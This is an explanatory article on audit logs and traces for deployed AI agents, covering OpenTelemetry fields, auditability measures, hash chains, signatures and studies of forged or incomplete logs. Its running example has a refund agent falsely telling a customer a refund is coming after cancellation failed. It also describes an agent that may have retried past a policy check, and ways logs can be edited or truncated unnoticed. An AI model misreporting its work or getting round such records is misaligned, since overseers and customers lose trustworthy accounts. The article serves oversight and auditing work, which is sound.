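# Audit Logs of Deployed AI Agents: User Feedback, Intent Detection and Tool-Use Traces

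## What is an audit log of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools to work towards a goal over several steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit code, search databases and pay out money. An audit log is a record that lets someone other than the operator establish what the agent did and whether it had permission to do it.

Such records matter more for agents than for chatbots, because agents can change things outside the conversation. A customer can see a chatbot's wrong answer and complain about it, but when an agent sends money to the wrong account, the error is in the payment system and the message on the screen may look fine. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent can look up the order, fetch the shop's refund policy and instruct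 the payment system to pay. If an outside accountant asks two months later why this refund went out, how much the accountant can learn depends on what the shop's software recorded at the time.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. It "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. To use a tool, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, that gives the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model along with the conversation so far. The model then writes either another tool call or an answer, and the cycle continues until something stops it.

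For the broken lamp, the cycle might run four times. On the first pass, the model receives the customer's message and a list of tools, and requests the order record, which the shop's software looks up in its database and returns. On the second, the model requests the refund policy. On the third, it requests the refund, and the payment system returns a confirmation. On the fourth, it tells the customer that the refund is on its way. That message contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

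Loops also end for worse reasons: the model reaches a length limit or refuses, or the run hits a cap on steps or spending. In an example from Anthropic, a coding agent repairs failing tests in four passes. It runs the tests and finds three failures, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally reports success. A cap of two passes would have stopped this run before the edit. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that real loops range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

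This makes record-keeping easy, because every action has to pass through ordinary software that can store the request and the result. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) counts this as an advantage over human agents, since developers can design an AI agent to record its activities automatically and in detail. But the shop can log only what its software sends to a tool and what comes back. For a refund, it can store the request and the confirmation; only the payment company can log what happened in between. Some tools, such as web search, may run on the model provider's servers, in which case the shop's software executes nothing and only receives a report of what ran.

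An agent may also split off a sub-task and do it separately or hand it to another agent. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide to the company's agent dashboard, includes a recorded case in which a main agent worked on one request for 97 seconds. During that time, two subagents worked for 24 and 21 seconds, partly in parallel, and the three agents together produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. In Anthropic's software, a subagent returns only its final response to the agent that called it. If the shop's agent had a subagent inspect the customer's photograph, the main conversation might contain only the subagent's conclusion.

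### From server logs to agent traces

A run is one execution of an agent on one request, from the first input to the final answer or stop. OpenAI calls roughly this a "turn", but Anthropic uses "turn" for a single pass through the loop, so the lamp refund is one turn in OpenAI's terms and four in Anthropic's. A trace is the linked record of all steps of one run. Each timed step in a trace is called a span and has a pointer to the step that caused it.

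Traces and spans are older than agents. Software traditionally records its activity in a server log, a file to which a program adds a line whenever something happens. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open project that supplies standard code for recording what software does, shows an example line that gives a time, an identifier, and the fact that somebody requested a website's front page. Lines like this usually lack context, such as where a call came from.

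An engineer running one program on one machine can live with that, but by 2010 Google could not, because its services could span many thousands of machines and consisted of modules that different teams might have written in different programming languages. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described the system Google built in response. Distributed tracing follows a single request through every service it touches. A root span covers the whole request, and the spans beneath it cover the steps.

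A refund run is structured much like a web request that passes through several services, so the technique also works for agents. OpenTelemetry has since published conventions for agents, and *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that these make each agent invocation, model call and tool call a span. But *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists things that the older formats do not fully capture, including retrieved passages, items in an agent's memory and the stated reasons for a tool call. A conventional span might record that the policy lookup succeeded in a fifth of a second, but not which sentence of the policy the refund was based on.

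Two proposals from 2024 brought agent logging into the research literature, each for different readers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is about governance, and aims to help regulators and investigators learn who uses agents, where, why and how. It assesses three measures: identifiers that mark an agent's actions as an agent's, real-time monitoring, and activity logs, which record certain inputs and outputs. One concern is harm that surfaces late. An agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire could entrench a bias that nobody notices for years, so its logs might have to be kept after the agent is no longer in use. The paper offers these measures as options for study and does not call for their immediate adoption.

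*AgentOps* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2024) takes a software engineering perspective and is written for developers who want to find bugs. It surveys 17 tools for observing agents and other applications of language models, and proposes a common scheme of nested spans for reasoning, planning, tasks, tool calls and so on. Of the 15 tools whose features it tabulates, all offered tracing and seven collected user feedback.

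### Four records that people confuse

The customer and the shop's support staff read the chat history to see who wrote what, but it may omit tool calls entirely. The conversation that the model works from can change during a session. When it nears the limit of what the model can take in, Anthropic's agent software replaces older messages with a summary, and early instructions may be lost. Anthropic suggests that developers who want the whole transcript archive it just before this happens.

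Developers use the debugging trace to learn why a run was slow, expensive or wrong. It can be by far the most detailed of these records, but it exists for their convenience, and they decide how much of it to keep. Celigo, which sells software that connects business applications, keeps its traces for 30 days by default and 180 at most, and its default setting leaves out the full prompts and the model's full output. With those defaults, the trace of the lamp refund would have been deleted by the time the accountant asked about it.

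Security and compliance staff read the log of administrators' changes, which lists who created, edited or deployed an agent, a tool or a rule, and when. Celigo calls this the "audit log" and calls the record of runs the "execution log", so someone who asks for an agent's audit log may receive a list of configuration edits in which no refund appears. An investigation can still need that list. Suppose the shop's policy excludes lamps from refunds and the agent paid one anyway. The trace shows that the agent made the payment, and the log of changes may show that an employee had rewritten the policy text the evening before.

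The audit log of the agent's conduct is for readers outside the operating team, such as an external auditor, a regulator, a court, or a customer who disputes a decision. They want to trace a harm to its source and connect it to someone's choices. Much of the log's content may come from the debugging trace. But these readers cannot simply trust the operator, so the log has to cover what the rules require and be protected against later alteration. It also helps if more than one party keeps a log. Chan and colleagues observe that the company deploying an agent can generally see all its outputs, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service but may learn more about the tool's effects. If the shop's log contains one refund for the lamp and the payment company's contains two, an auditor can start by investigating that discrepancy.

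Sharing an agent's logs with outsiders raises a privacy problem, because a log of what an agent did on someone's behalf is more or less a log of what that person did. Chan and colleagues therefore propose different levels of access. Some readers would get only summary statistics, and others would get records without names. Access to identifiable records would require a compelling need and perhaps approval from a third party.

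### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) distinguishes three easily confused terms. Accountability is the goal, met when an auditor can determine whether the agent followed the rules and, if not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is a property of systems that produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

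They illustrate the difference with a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Suppose the log contains the database query and the email, but not that a policy check blocked a different email the agent first tried to send, or that a human approved a modified version. An auditor then cannot tell whether the agent sent the email without being blocked or retried and got around the check. More careful auditing would not help, because the evidence was never recorded. The same would be true at the shop if large refunds needed a manager's approval and the software did not record approvals. Nian and colleagues call such cases undecidable, a third verdict alongside compliance and violation.

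Nian and colleagues' central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition, because they define accountability by what an auditor can determine from the record alone. In the everyday sense, a customer with a bank statement can hold a shop to account without any log. The claim is stronger when the question is what went wrong inside the system. A bank statement can show that the wrong sum arrived, but not whether the cause was a mistake by the model, a faulty tool, an edited policy or a careless manager. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system, so for now the scheme is a specification that nobody has tried from start to finish.

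### Signs of failure and how to score them

An audit usually starts from a known complaint, but operators also search the log for signs of runs that went wrong without anyone complaining. Some of these signs come from users. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on request, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is a reaction from which an analyst infers how satisfied the user was, such as rephrasing a question, undoing an edit or leaving. Dong and colleagues, drawing on the documentation of Langfuse, one of the tools they survey, describe explicit feedback as simple to collect but often sparse and low-quality, and implicit feedback as harder to implement but often more frequent and reliable.

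Other signs come from labeling the log itself. Intent classification categorizes a user's message by what the user wants done, such as "refund" or "exchange". An LLM judge is a language model that labels or scores logs according to written criteria, such as whether the agent checked the policy before it paid. A judge's answers can vary from one run to the next, so Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the judge's input, criteria and decision as well.

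Each of these signs amounts to a detector that flags some runs and passes over the rest, and three numbers describe how well it does. Prevalence is the share of all runs that have the property in question, here failure. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real failures. Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 requests, with these invented counts:

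| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 runs, 50 failed, so prevalence is 5%. Of the 80 flagged runs, 40 were failures, so precision is 50%. Those 40 are out of 50 failures in total, so recall is 80%. Someone reading a dashboard can easily mistake the share of flagged runs, 8%, for the failure rate, which is 5%.

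Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of runs that fail. Suppose the agent improves until only 5 runs in 1,000 fail, while the detector stays the same. The detector still catches four in five failures, so it finds 4. It also still flags about 4% of the successful runs, which now makes 42 false alarms. Precision therefore falls from 50% to about 9%.

How much that matters depends on the purpose. In an example from Kirgis and colleagues, a coding agent deletes a database so rarely that a person can check the flagged runs by hand, and the analyst should worry mainly about the deletions that the detector misses. Missed deletions are also the hardest to count. Measuring precision only requires reading the flagged runs, but measuring recall requires searching the unflagged ones, and in the table above a random sample of 100 unflagged runs would contain about one failure on average.

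## What does the log record about each run?

Suppose another customer of the online shop writes to the refund agent, "Please cancel order 7316 and refund me." The order is for a $64 kettle. The shop's software sorts the message into the correct category and then starts the agent. The agent looks up the order and tries to cancel it, but the cancellation tool returns a message that the order has already shipped. The agent never requests a refund from the payment system, but it tells the customer that the refund is on its way. The customer has no reason to doubt this and clicks thumbs-up.

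If the shop's software stores everything that passes through it, the trace of this run looks like this:

| Span | Parent | Start | Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 14:02:07.0 | Agent run | "Please cancel order 7316 and refund me." | Final answer, from span 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 14:02:07.1 | Intent classifier | Customer's message | `cancel_and_refund` |
| 3 | 1 | 14:02:07.5 | Model call | Instructions, message, list of tools | Request to look up order 7316 |
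| 4 | 1 | 14:02:09.6 | Tool `look_up_order` | Order 7316 | Kettle, $64, customer 4471, "packing" |
| 5 | 1 | 14:02:10.0 | Model call | Everything so far | Request to cancel order 7316 |
| 6 | 1 | 14:02:11.9 | Tool `cancel_order` | Order 7316 | Not cancelled: "already shipped" |
| 7 | 1 | 14:02:12.4 | Model call | Everything so far | "All done. Your refund is on its way." |

At 14:02:41 the software stores the thumbs-up in a separate entry, together with the identifier of the run.

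The agent's last message is the only false statement in the table. To see this, a reader has to compare the message with span 6 and notice that there is no refund span.

### The fields of the log

Each span has more fields than fit in one row. The main ones for the kettle run are below, with their names from OpenTelemetry's conventions.

| Field | Value in the kettle run | OpenTelemetry name |
|---|---|---|
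| Run | 58c1 | trace ID |
| Parent | Span 1, for spans 2 to 7 | parent span ID |
| Conversation | 2093 | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Time | Start and end of each span | start and end of each span |
| User | Customer 4471, logged in | shop's own field |
| Authority | May cancel this customer's orders and refund up to $100 | shop's own field |
| Model requested | example-model | `gen_ai.request.model` |
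| Model that answered | example-model-2026-09-03 | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Agent version | 3.2 | `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Prompt version | 12 | shop's own field |
| Intent label | `cancel_and_refund` | shop's own field |
| Tool name | `cancel_order` | `gen_ai.tool.name` |
| Arguments | Order 7316 | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
| Result | "already shipped" | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| Error | None | `error.type` |
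| Retry | None | shop's own field |
| Approval | None requested | shop's own field |
| Handover | None | a further `invoke_agent` span |
| Final answer | "All done. Your refund is on its way." | `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| Rating | Thumbs-up | `gen_ai.evaluation.result` |

The parent field shows which agent run a step belonged to, but not which model call led to a particular tool call. Spans 2 to 7 all have span 1 as their parent, and the sample traces in Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide by a database company, have the same structure. In a run this short, a reader can work out the model call from the times and the order number, but this gets harder when an agent calls several tools at once. Nian and colleagues consider it a structural gap that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on.

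The log records both the model the shop requested and the model that answered, because the second may have a more specific name. In an example from Greptime, a program requests gpt-4o and gets an answer from gpt-4o-2024-08-06. If the provider later uses the general name for a newer version, the agent's behaviour may change even though the shop has changed nothing, and only the second field would show the new version. The prompt version shows when the shop has changed the prompt.

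The error field is empty even though the cancellation failed. OpenTelemetry reserves `error.type` for operations that end in an error, such as a timeout. The cancellation tool worked properly and returned a refusal, so a search for errors would miss this run unless the shop had programmed refusals to count as errors.

A retry needs its own entry whenever money is involved. If the connection to the payment company breaks and the software tries again, the first attempt may have gone through, and a log that merges the two attempts would hide a possible double payment. Approval decisions also need an entry, even when the request is denied. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that some of them helped build, which checks each tool call before it runs and stores the decision with it as allow, block, or pending (a person has to decide). Without such a field, an auditor may be unable to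 tell a call that the software blocked from one that the model never requested.

Honeycomb, a company whose software displays traces, tells developers that when one agent hands work to another, the first should record the handover and the second should record its own model and tool calls under its own name. Honeycomb's display shows spans without an agent name under "Unknown".

The rating arrives after the run has ended, so the software has to attach it by identifier. Suppose the customer had also asked about the kettle's warranty before clicking thumbs-up. If the shop had stored the click with only the conversation's number, nobody could tell whether the customer liked the refund answer or the warranty answer. OpenTelemetry's evaluation event has fields for a score, a label, an explanation and a reference to the response. It was designed for evaluation software, but a shop could also use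 it to store clicks, as long as its reports separate customers' clicks from an LLM judge's scores.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions in practice

OpenTelemetry set up a working group for generative AI in April 2024, at first only to standardize how programs record calls to a model. The group has since added agents, tools and evaluation results, and renamed some fields. Version 1.37 of the conventions, for instance, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Version 1.41 was current in May 2026. In June the project moved the generative AI conventions into a separate collection with its own version numbers, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports no official release there as of 21 August. The conventions are still marked "Development", so the names may change again.

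OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing recording software not to switch to the new field names by default, so two logs from the same month may use different names for the same thing. An analyst who searches those logs years later for `gen_ai.provider.name` would miss every run recorded under the old name. A log should therefore record which version of the conventions it follows.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only two fields in every span for an agent run, the kind of operation and the model's provider. Software must add others, such as the conversation identifier and the agent's name and version, when they are available. The text of the conversation and the agent's instructions are "opt-in", so software leaves them out unless somebody switches them on. According to Greptime, software should record the arguments and results of tool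 calls only where privacy policies permit.

With the text switched off, the trace of the kettle run shrinks to something like this:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent          7.4 s
├── classify_intent                0.3 s   cancel_and_refund
├── chat example-model             2.0 s
├── execute_tool look_up_order     0.3 s
├── chat example-model             1.8 s
├── execute_tool cancel_order      0.4 s
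└── chat example-model             1.9 s
```

An analyst could still notice that a request labelled `cancel_and_refund` led to no refund call. But there would also be no refund call if the agent had correctly explained that the kettle had shipped and the customer would have to return it. Only the result of `cancel_order` and the final message distinguish the two cases, and this version of the log contains neither.

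The default protects customers' privacy, since their messages to a shop can contain personal information. Developers who want the text can store it in the span, where anyone with access to the traces can read it, or store it separately and put only a link in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for sensitive data and large volumes, because the shop can then set different access rights and deletion dates for the text. However, if the shop deletes the text before the trace, the link no longer works.

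Filling in the fields also requires code for each software framework used to build agents. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), developers have to find where recording code can attach, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it working as the framework changes. This takes so much engineering time that OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

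Some products already label their spans. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, documents an agent toolkit called Strands that labels its spans `invoke_agent`, `execute_tool` and `chat`, and AWS's evaluation service sorts the spans by these labels. But products can still use different identifiers. AWS's hosting service adds `session.id`, whereas Honeycomb groups spans by `gen_ai.conversation.id`, so a team that uses both may have to translate one into the other.

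Anthropic's toolkit for building agents can export OpenTelemetry data on which tools an agent called, how long each model request took, how many tokens (the word fragments that models process) the request used and where failures occurred. Anthropic added trace export to its wider developer platform as a public test version in October 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). OpenAI's dashboard shows each step's recorded inputs, outputs, duration and status, and tracing is on by default for new sessions. A shop that used this dashboard would probably find the words "already shipped" there without changing any settings.

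### Inputs, execution and outputs

Kirgis and colleagues divide what a log should contain into inputs, execution and outputs, which makes it easier to judge what a log lacks. Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the task, the constraints, the list of tools, the stopping conditions and any standing instructions to the model. Execution is the loop of model responses, tool calls, results and error messages. Outputs are the final submission and its grading.

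In the kettle run, the inputs are the customer's message, version 12 of the prompt and the list of tools. Spans 3 to 6 are the execution, and the final message is the output. The grading has no exact counterpart, because Kirgis and colleagues wrote their definition for benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with known solutions, and a deployed agent's tasks don't come with solutions. The shop has only a thumbs-up from the customer, who did not know that the cancellation had failed.

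The inputs are the easiest part to lose because no single party holds them all. In a benchmark run, they are split among the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider. Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received. At the shop, one employee may maintain the prompt and another the tool descriptions, while the provider may add further instructions.

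An analyst may need only the record of an agent's execution to learn which tools it can use, but needs the agent's instructions to learn whether it broke them. For example, if version 12 of the prompt told the agent to end every cancellation request with the sentence "Your refund is on its way", the agent was following its instructions when it misled the customer, and nobody could discover this from the tool calls.

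### Why a recorded action may still be useless

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Four concern the log's content, which must let the auditor recover the agent's actions, see the phases of the run, check policies and attribute responsibility. The fifth is integrity, meaning protection against later alteration. Nian and colleagues give two measures for each condition.

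The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for each action it contains. Say the relevant actions in the kettle run are the two tool calls, and an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each one: the tool's name, the time, the arguments and the result. The shortened trace contains both calls, so its coverage is 100%, but it has only two of the four fields for each call, so its fidelity is 50%.

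Fidelity is a crude measure because it weights every field equally. A log without the times and a log without the results would each score 75%, but only the log without the results would leave out that the kettle had already shipped.

Their example of a company agent whose email disclosed something it should not have shows that a log can record an action without recording it usefully. Suppose the log has one entry for the database query and another for the email. If the query entry omits what the agent requested and what the database returned, the auditor cannot tell whether the disclosed information came from the customer records. Even complete entries for both actions would not be enough, because the log would still lack the blocked first attempt and the human approval.

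The condition on phases addresses this second gap. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of a run's phases that an auditor can identify in the log, and gap burden is the total length of the missing phases, in steps or time. One could divide the email run into six phases: query, first attempt, block, rewriting, approval and sending. The log contains two of them, so coverage is 33%. If each phase is one step, the gap burden is four steps. Nian and colleagues want both numbers because a log with 90% coverage might be missing one step or a thousand.

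Calculating the share of actions or phases that a log contains requires knowing the total, including those the log omits, so the log alone is not enough. A shop could get the total from test runs that it watches closely, or from someone else's records, such as the payment company's.

The same difficulty affects the most important fact about the kettle run, that no refund call took place. The trace establishes only that the log contains no such call. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that phase coverage cannot distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that software might have to mark when each phase begins and ends, and they treat the problem as unsolved. The shop could at least have its software end every run by logging the number of calls to each tool. An entry reading "refund calls: 0" is better evidence than a missing entry, although it still depends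 on the counter working.

### When one missing field prevents a verdict

Nian and colleagues restrict their third condition to structural policies, which are rules that a program can check mechanically. One of their examples is a rule that the user must approve a certain tool before the agent uses it. The two measures are the share of rules that someone can decide from the log, and the delay between a violation and when someone can establish it from the log.

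Nian and colleagues then prove a proposition about undecidable rules. A rule is undecidable for a run if at least one step could supply the fields that a verdict requires, but one of those fields is missing from all such steps. The proof takes a few lines, because a verdict requires every field, and they say themselves that this is "not a deep result". It matters in practice because the format of a log can make a rule uncheckable in every run, however many events the log contains.

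Suppose the shop has a rule that the agent may request a cancellation only for the customer who placed the order. Checking it requires the identity of the logged-in customer, the order number in the cancellation request and the name or number of the customer who placed that order. The full trace has all three: customer 4471 was logged in, the agent requested the cancellation of order 7316, and `look_up_order` had returned customer 4471 as the buyer, so the agent complied. The shortened trace lacks the order number and the buyer, so the shop can't check the rule for this run or any other run recorded with the same settings. If four of the shop's ten rules depend on the arguments of tool calls, the shop can check at most 60% of its rules using a log without arguments.

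The proposition holds only if "required" means that neither a verdict of compliance nor one of violation is possible without the field. Suppose a rule says that the order must belong to the customer and must also have cost less than $500. If the log doesn't record the buyer but shows that the order cost $900, the agent has broken the rule, whoever the buyer was. For rules like this, a missing field rules out a verdict of compliance but not always one of violation.

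An auditor may be unable to tell whether someone approved an action even when the log records approvals for other steps. For example, if an agent pays two refunds in one run and the log contains a manager's approval for only one of them, the auditor cannot tell whether anybody approved the other.

A more serious limit is that the kettle run broke a different type of rule. The agent should not promise a refund that nobody has requested from the payment system, and checking this requires understanding the final message. Nian and colleagues leave rules about meaning to future research. In this case, the shop could get around the problem by forbidding the agent to announce refunds in its own words and giving it a tool, say `confirm_refund`, that sends a standard message. A program could then check whether every confirmation followed a successful refund, though someone would still have to check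 that the agent never announced a refund in free text.

### Who was responsible?

The fourth condition is that the auditor can trace an action back to whoever started it. Nian and colleagues describe a chain that might run from a user to an agent, then to a skill (an add-on that extends what the agent can do), a tool and an outside service. In their example, one agent delegates a task to another, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task, so the second agent looks responsible for everything.

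Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of members the auditor can recover, counting back from whatever carried out the action. For the cancellation request, the chain might have four members: the warehouse's order system, the cancellation tool, the refund agent and customer 4471. If the log omits the customer, the auditor can recover only three. If the auditor can also recover only three of four members for the order look-up, the average depth across the two actions is three, but completeness is zero because neither chain is whole.

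A complete chain lists only those who took part in the run, so it does not by itself establish who is to blame. For example, it omits an employee who wrote a misleading prompt last month. To identify that employee, the auditor has to look up the prompt version in the log of administrators' changes.

In the formal definition, a run is auditable if every main measure reaches a threshold, and each operator sets its own thresholds. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they give no guidance on where to set them. If an operator declares its agent auditable, people should therefore also ask for its thresholds.

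### What even a full trace may miss

The trace of the kettle run covers about seven seconds of activity in one company's software. At 14:02:09 the order system reported that the shop was packing the kettle, and two seconds later the cancellation tool returned a message that it had already shipped. The parcel may have left in between, or the order system may have been an hour out of date. The warehouse's records might show which explanation is right, but the trace cannot. The trace also omits anything that happened after the run. If an employee noticed the mistake the next morning and refunded the $64 by hand, the agent's log would not contain that refund.

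The log has to include a copy of any information the agent retrieves, or at least identify its version, because that information can also change. If a shop saves space by logging only that the agent looked up order 7316, someone who repeats the lookup two months later will find "delivered" instead of the status the agent retrieved.

The model's reasoning may also be missing from the log. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and Kirgis and colleagues consider this text especially important because an agent's intentions often appear there before it acts on them. Wang points out that the OpenTelemetry conventions do not expose this text when a provider keeps it private. Since version 1.41, they have included a count of the tokens a model used for reasoning. The shop might learn that the model used 400 reasoning tokens between "already shipped" and "All done", but not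 whether it had misread the reply or decided to please the customer.

Whole steps can also be missing from the log. Some companies collect their logs at a gateway, a program that carries traffic between their software and the model providers. Wang, whose company sells a gateway, notes that gateways cannot record tool calls and other work that never pass through them. At the shop, a gateway would record spans 3, 5 and 7, and the tools might leave no entries.

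The last gap in the log appears when the work passes to another company. Suppose the warehouse is a separate business and the shop's agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Greptime explains that, without further measures, the two sides produce unconnected traces. OpenTelemetry addresses this by having the agent's software send its trace identifier with the request, so that the warehouse's spans can appear beneath the shop's. Both companies have to support this, and the shop still cannot read the warehouse's spans unless the warehouse shares them. If the warehouse's own agent decides which parcels it can still stop, the shop's log may show only the result of that decision, "already shipped".

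Nian and colleagues expect this to be normal when several companies' systems work together, because there may be no party that holds the complete trace. They add that people routinely copy an agent's output into emails, reports and support tickets, which loses the identifiers. When the kettle customer complains, the shop may receive only a pasted sentence about a coming refund, and support staff will have to find out which run it came from.

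## What makes a log fit to serve as evidence?

The trace of the kettle run can settle the customer's complaint only if nobody at the shop could have edited it unnoticed. In an ordinary database, an employee with access could change "already shipped" to "cancelled", and the agent would appear to have cancelled the order as asked.

Integrity, the fifth condition Nian and colleagues set for an auditable agent, concerns edits like this one. They grade it on four levels. At level 0 (none), anyone with access can change entries without detection. At level 1 (append-only), nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing mathematical ties each entry to its content. At level 2 (hash-chained), each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it. At level 3 (signed), a digital signature lets outsiders check the entries without relying on the operator's system. Only two of the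 approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed had any protection that would reveal tampering.

### A chain of three records

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a small change gives a completely different one. For a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software calculates each hash from the current record and the previous hash:

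h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Here is a chain of three records from the kettle run, with invented hashes of four characters (SHA-256 hashes usually appear as 64):

```
h(1) = H(h(0), "look_up_order 7316: packing")         = a41f
h(2) = H(h(1), "cancel_order 7316: already shipped")  = 7c02
h(3) = H(h(2), "answer: your refund is on its way")   = 31d8
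```

To check the log, an auditor recalculates each record's hash from the record and the stored hash before it, then compares the result with the hash stored for that record. Suppose an employee changes "already shipped" to "cancelled" in record 2 and changes nothing else. The auditor gets, say, e95b instead of 7c02 for record 2, so that record fails the check. Record 3 still passes, because its hash is calculated from the stored 7c02, which has not changed.

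A more careful employee would also replace 7c02 with e95b. Record 2 then passes, but record 3 fails, because hashing it together with e95b doesn't give 31d8. The employee can fix that too by recalculating the last hash.

| What the employee changes | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of record 2 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Text of record 2, h(2) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
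| Text of record 2, h(2), h(3) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An employee would need a short program, but no secret information, to rebuild the chain in a log with a million records. Anyone who controls the whole chain can therefore rebuild it from any point.

Deleting records from the end is even easier, because the remaining hashes stay correct. If the employee deletes record 3, the agent's false promise disappears and the other two records still pass the check. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a test of such a log, in which the check flagged entries whose tool, time or arguments had been changed but missed deletions from the end.

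### Signatures and copies held elsewhere

A rebuilt chain ends in a different hash, so an outsider who has the old hash can detect the change. Suppose the shop's software emails the number of records and the latest hash to the accountant every midnight. If an employee later alters or deletes anything from before midnight, the log no longer matches the accountant's copy. The accountant stores only a few characters a day and learns nothing about customers from them. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, recommends keeping both the hash and the count outside the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, suggests storing the latest hash in a public log or in cloud storage that refuses changes. An edit made between the run and the next midnight would still go undetected, so a shorter interval gives more protection.

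The shop's software signs records with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. An employee who can edit the database but cannot use the private key therefore cannot rebuild a signed chain, but the shop itself can, because it can sign the new version.

The four-level scale is therefore a poor guide to whom a log protects. If the operator holds the signing key, a signed log may protect a customer against that operator less than an unsigned hash chain whose latest hash is with the accountant. Signing each record separately would also qualify for level 3, but someone could still delete a whole record without leaving an invalid signature.

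A log also has to be protected early. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log cannot certify that nobody changed it before the signing. If the shop signs the kettle trace only after the customer complains, the signature can reveal only changes made after it was signed.

### False entries in an intact chain

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log, but not whether the entries were true when written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider's own log, then made aider's software write false logs. In 14 runs the software omitted a model reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

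That result follows from how chains work and doesn't show how often real logs are wrong. But Dai and colleagues also found gaps they had not caused. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the software rejected the reply, requested a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those logs indicated a gap.

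Careful reading is a weak defence against tampering. Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether the logs had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 85% of the altered logs but also flagged 42% of the originals. The researchers had refined their changes until a strong model could not pick out the altered copy even with the original beside it, so readers would probably catch clumsier forgeries more often.

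Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give a general argument that better protection of the log cannot show that it is complete. Suppose the shop claims that a manager approved every refund above $100, and its signed log contains two such refunds, both approved. The agent may have paid only these two, or it may also have paid a third without approval that the software never logged. The log, its hashes and its signatures would be identical in both cases, so no method that reads only the log can confirm the claim. The accountant's copy of the latest hash doesn't help, because it would also be identical in both cases.

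A single $150 refund by the agent in the payment company's records is enough to disprove the claim, provided that the shop's log of approvals is complete and contains no approval for that refund. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs evidence that covers every refund. The proofs by Zhao and colleagues assume that outside parties keep accurate records and that the operator may omit actions but never invents them. An operator that also invented entries would be harder to audit.

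Where an approval comes from also matters. Zhao and colleagues give a constructed example of a firm that requires a person to approve emailed attachments through a separate permission server. The agent's own chat window logs a click on a confirmation, but the server has no matching approval, so the email breaks the rule. The approval must also specify the recipient and the file. At the shop, it would have to specify the order and the amount. Otherwise, a manager's approval of a $120 refund might seem to cover one of $1,200.

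### Comparing two logs

If a log's own contents cannot show whether it is complete, someone has to compare it with a record that the agent's software did not write. Dai and colleagues tested this by routing all traffic between the agent's software and the model through a separate program that kept its own log. They also logged every process the agent started and every file it changed. Comparing the agent's log with these records in both directions shows what it omits, adds or changes.

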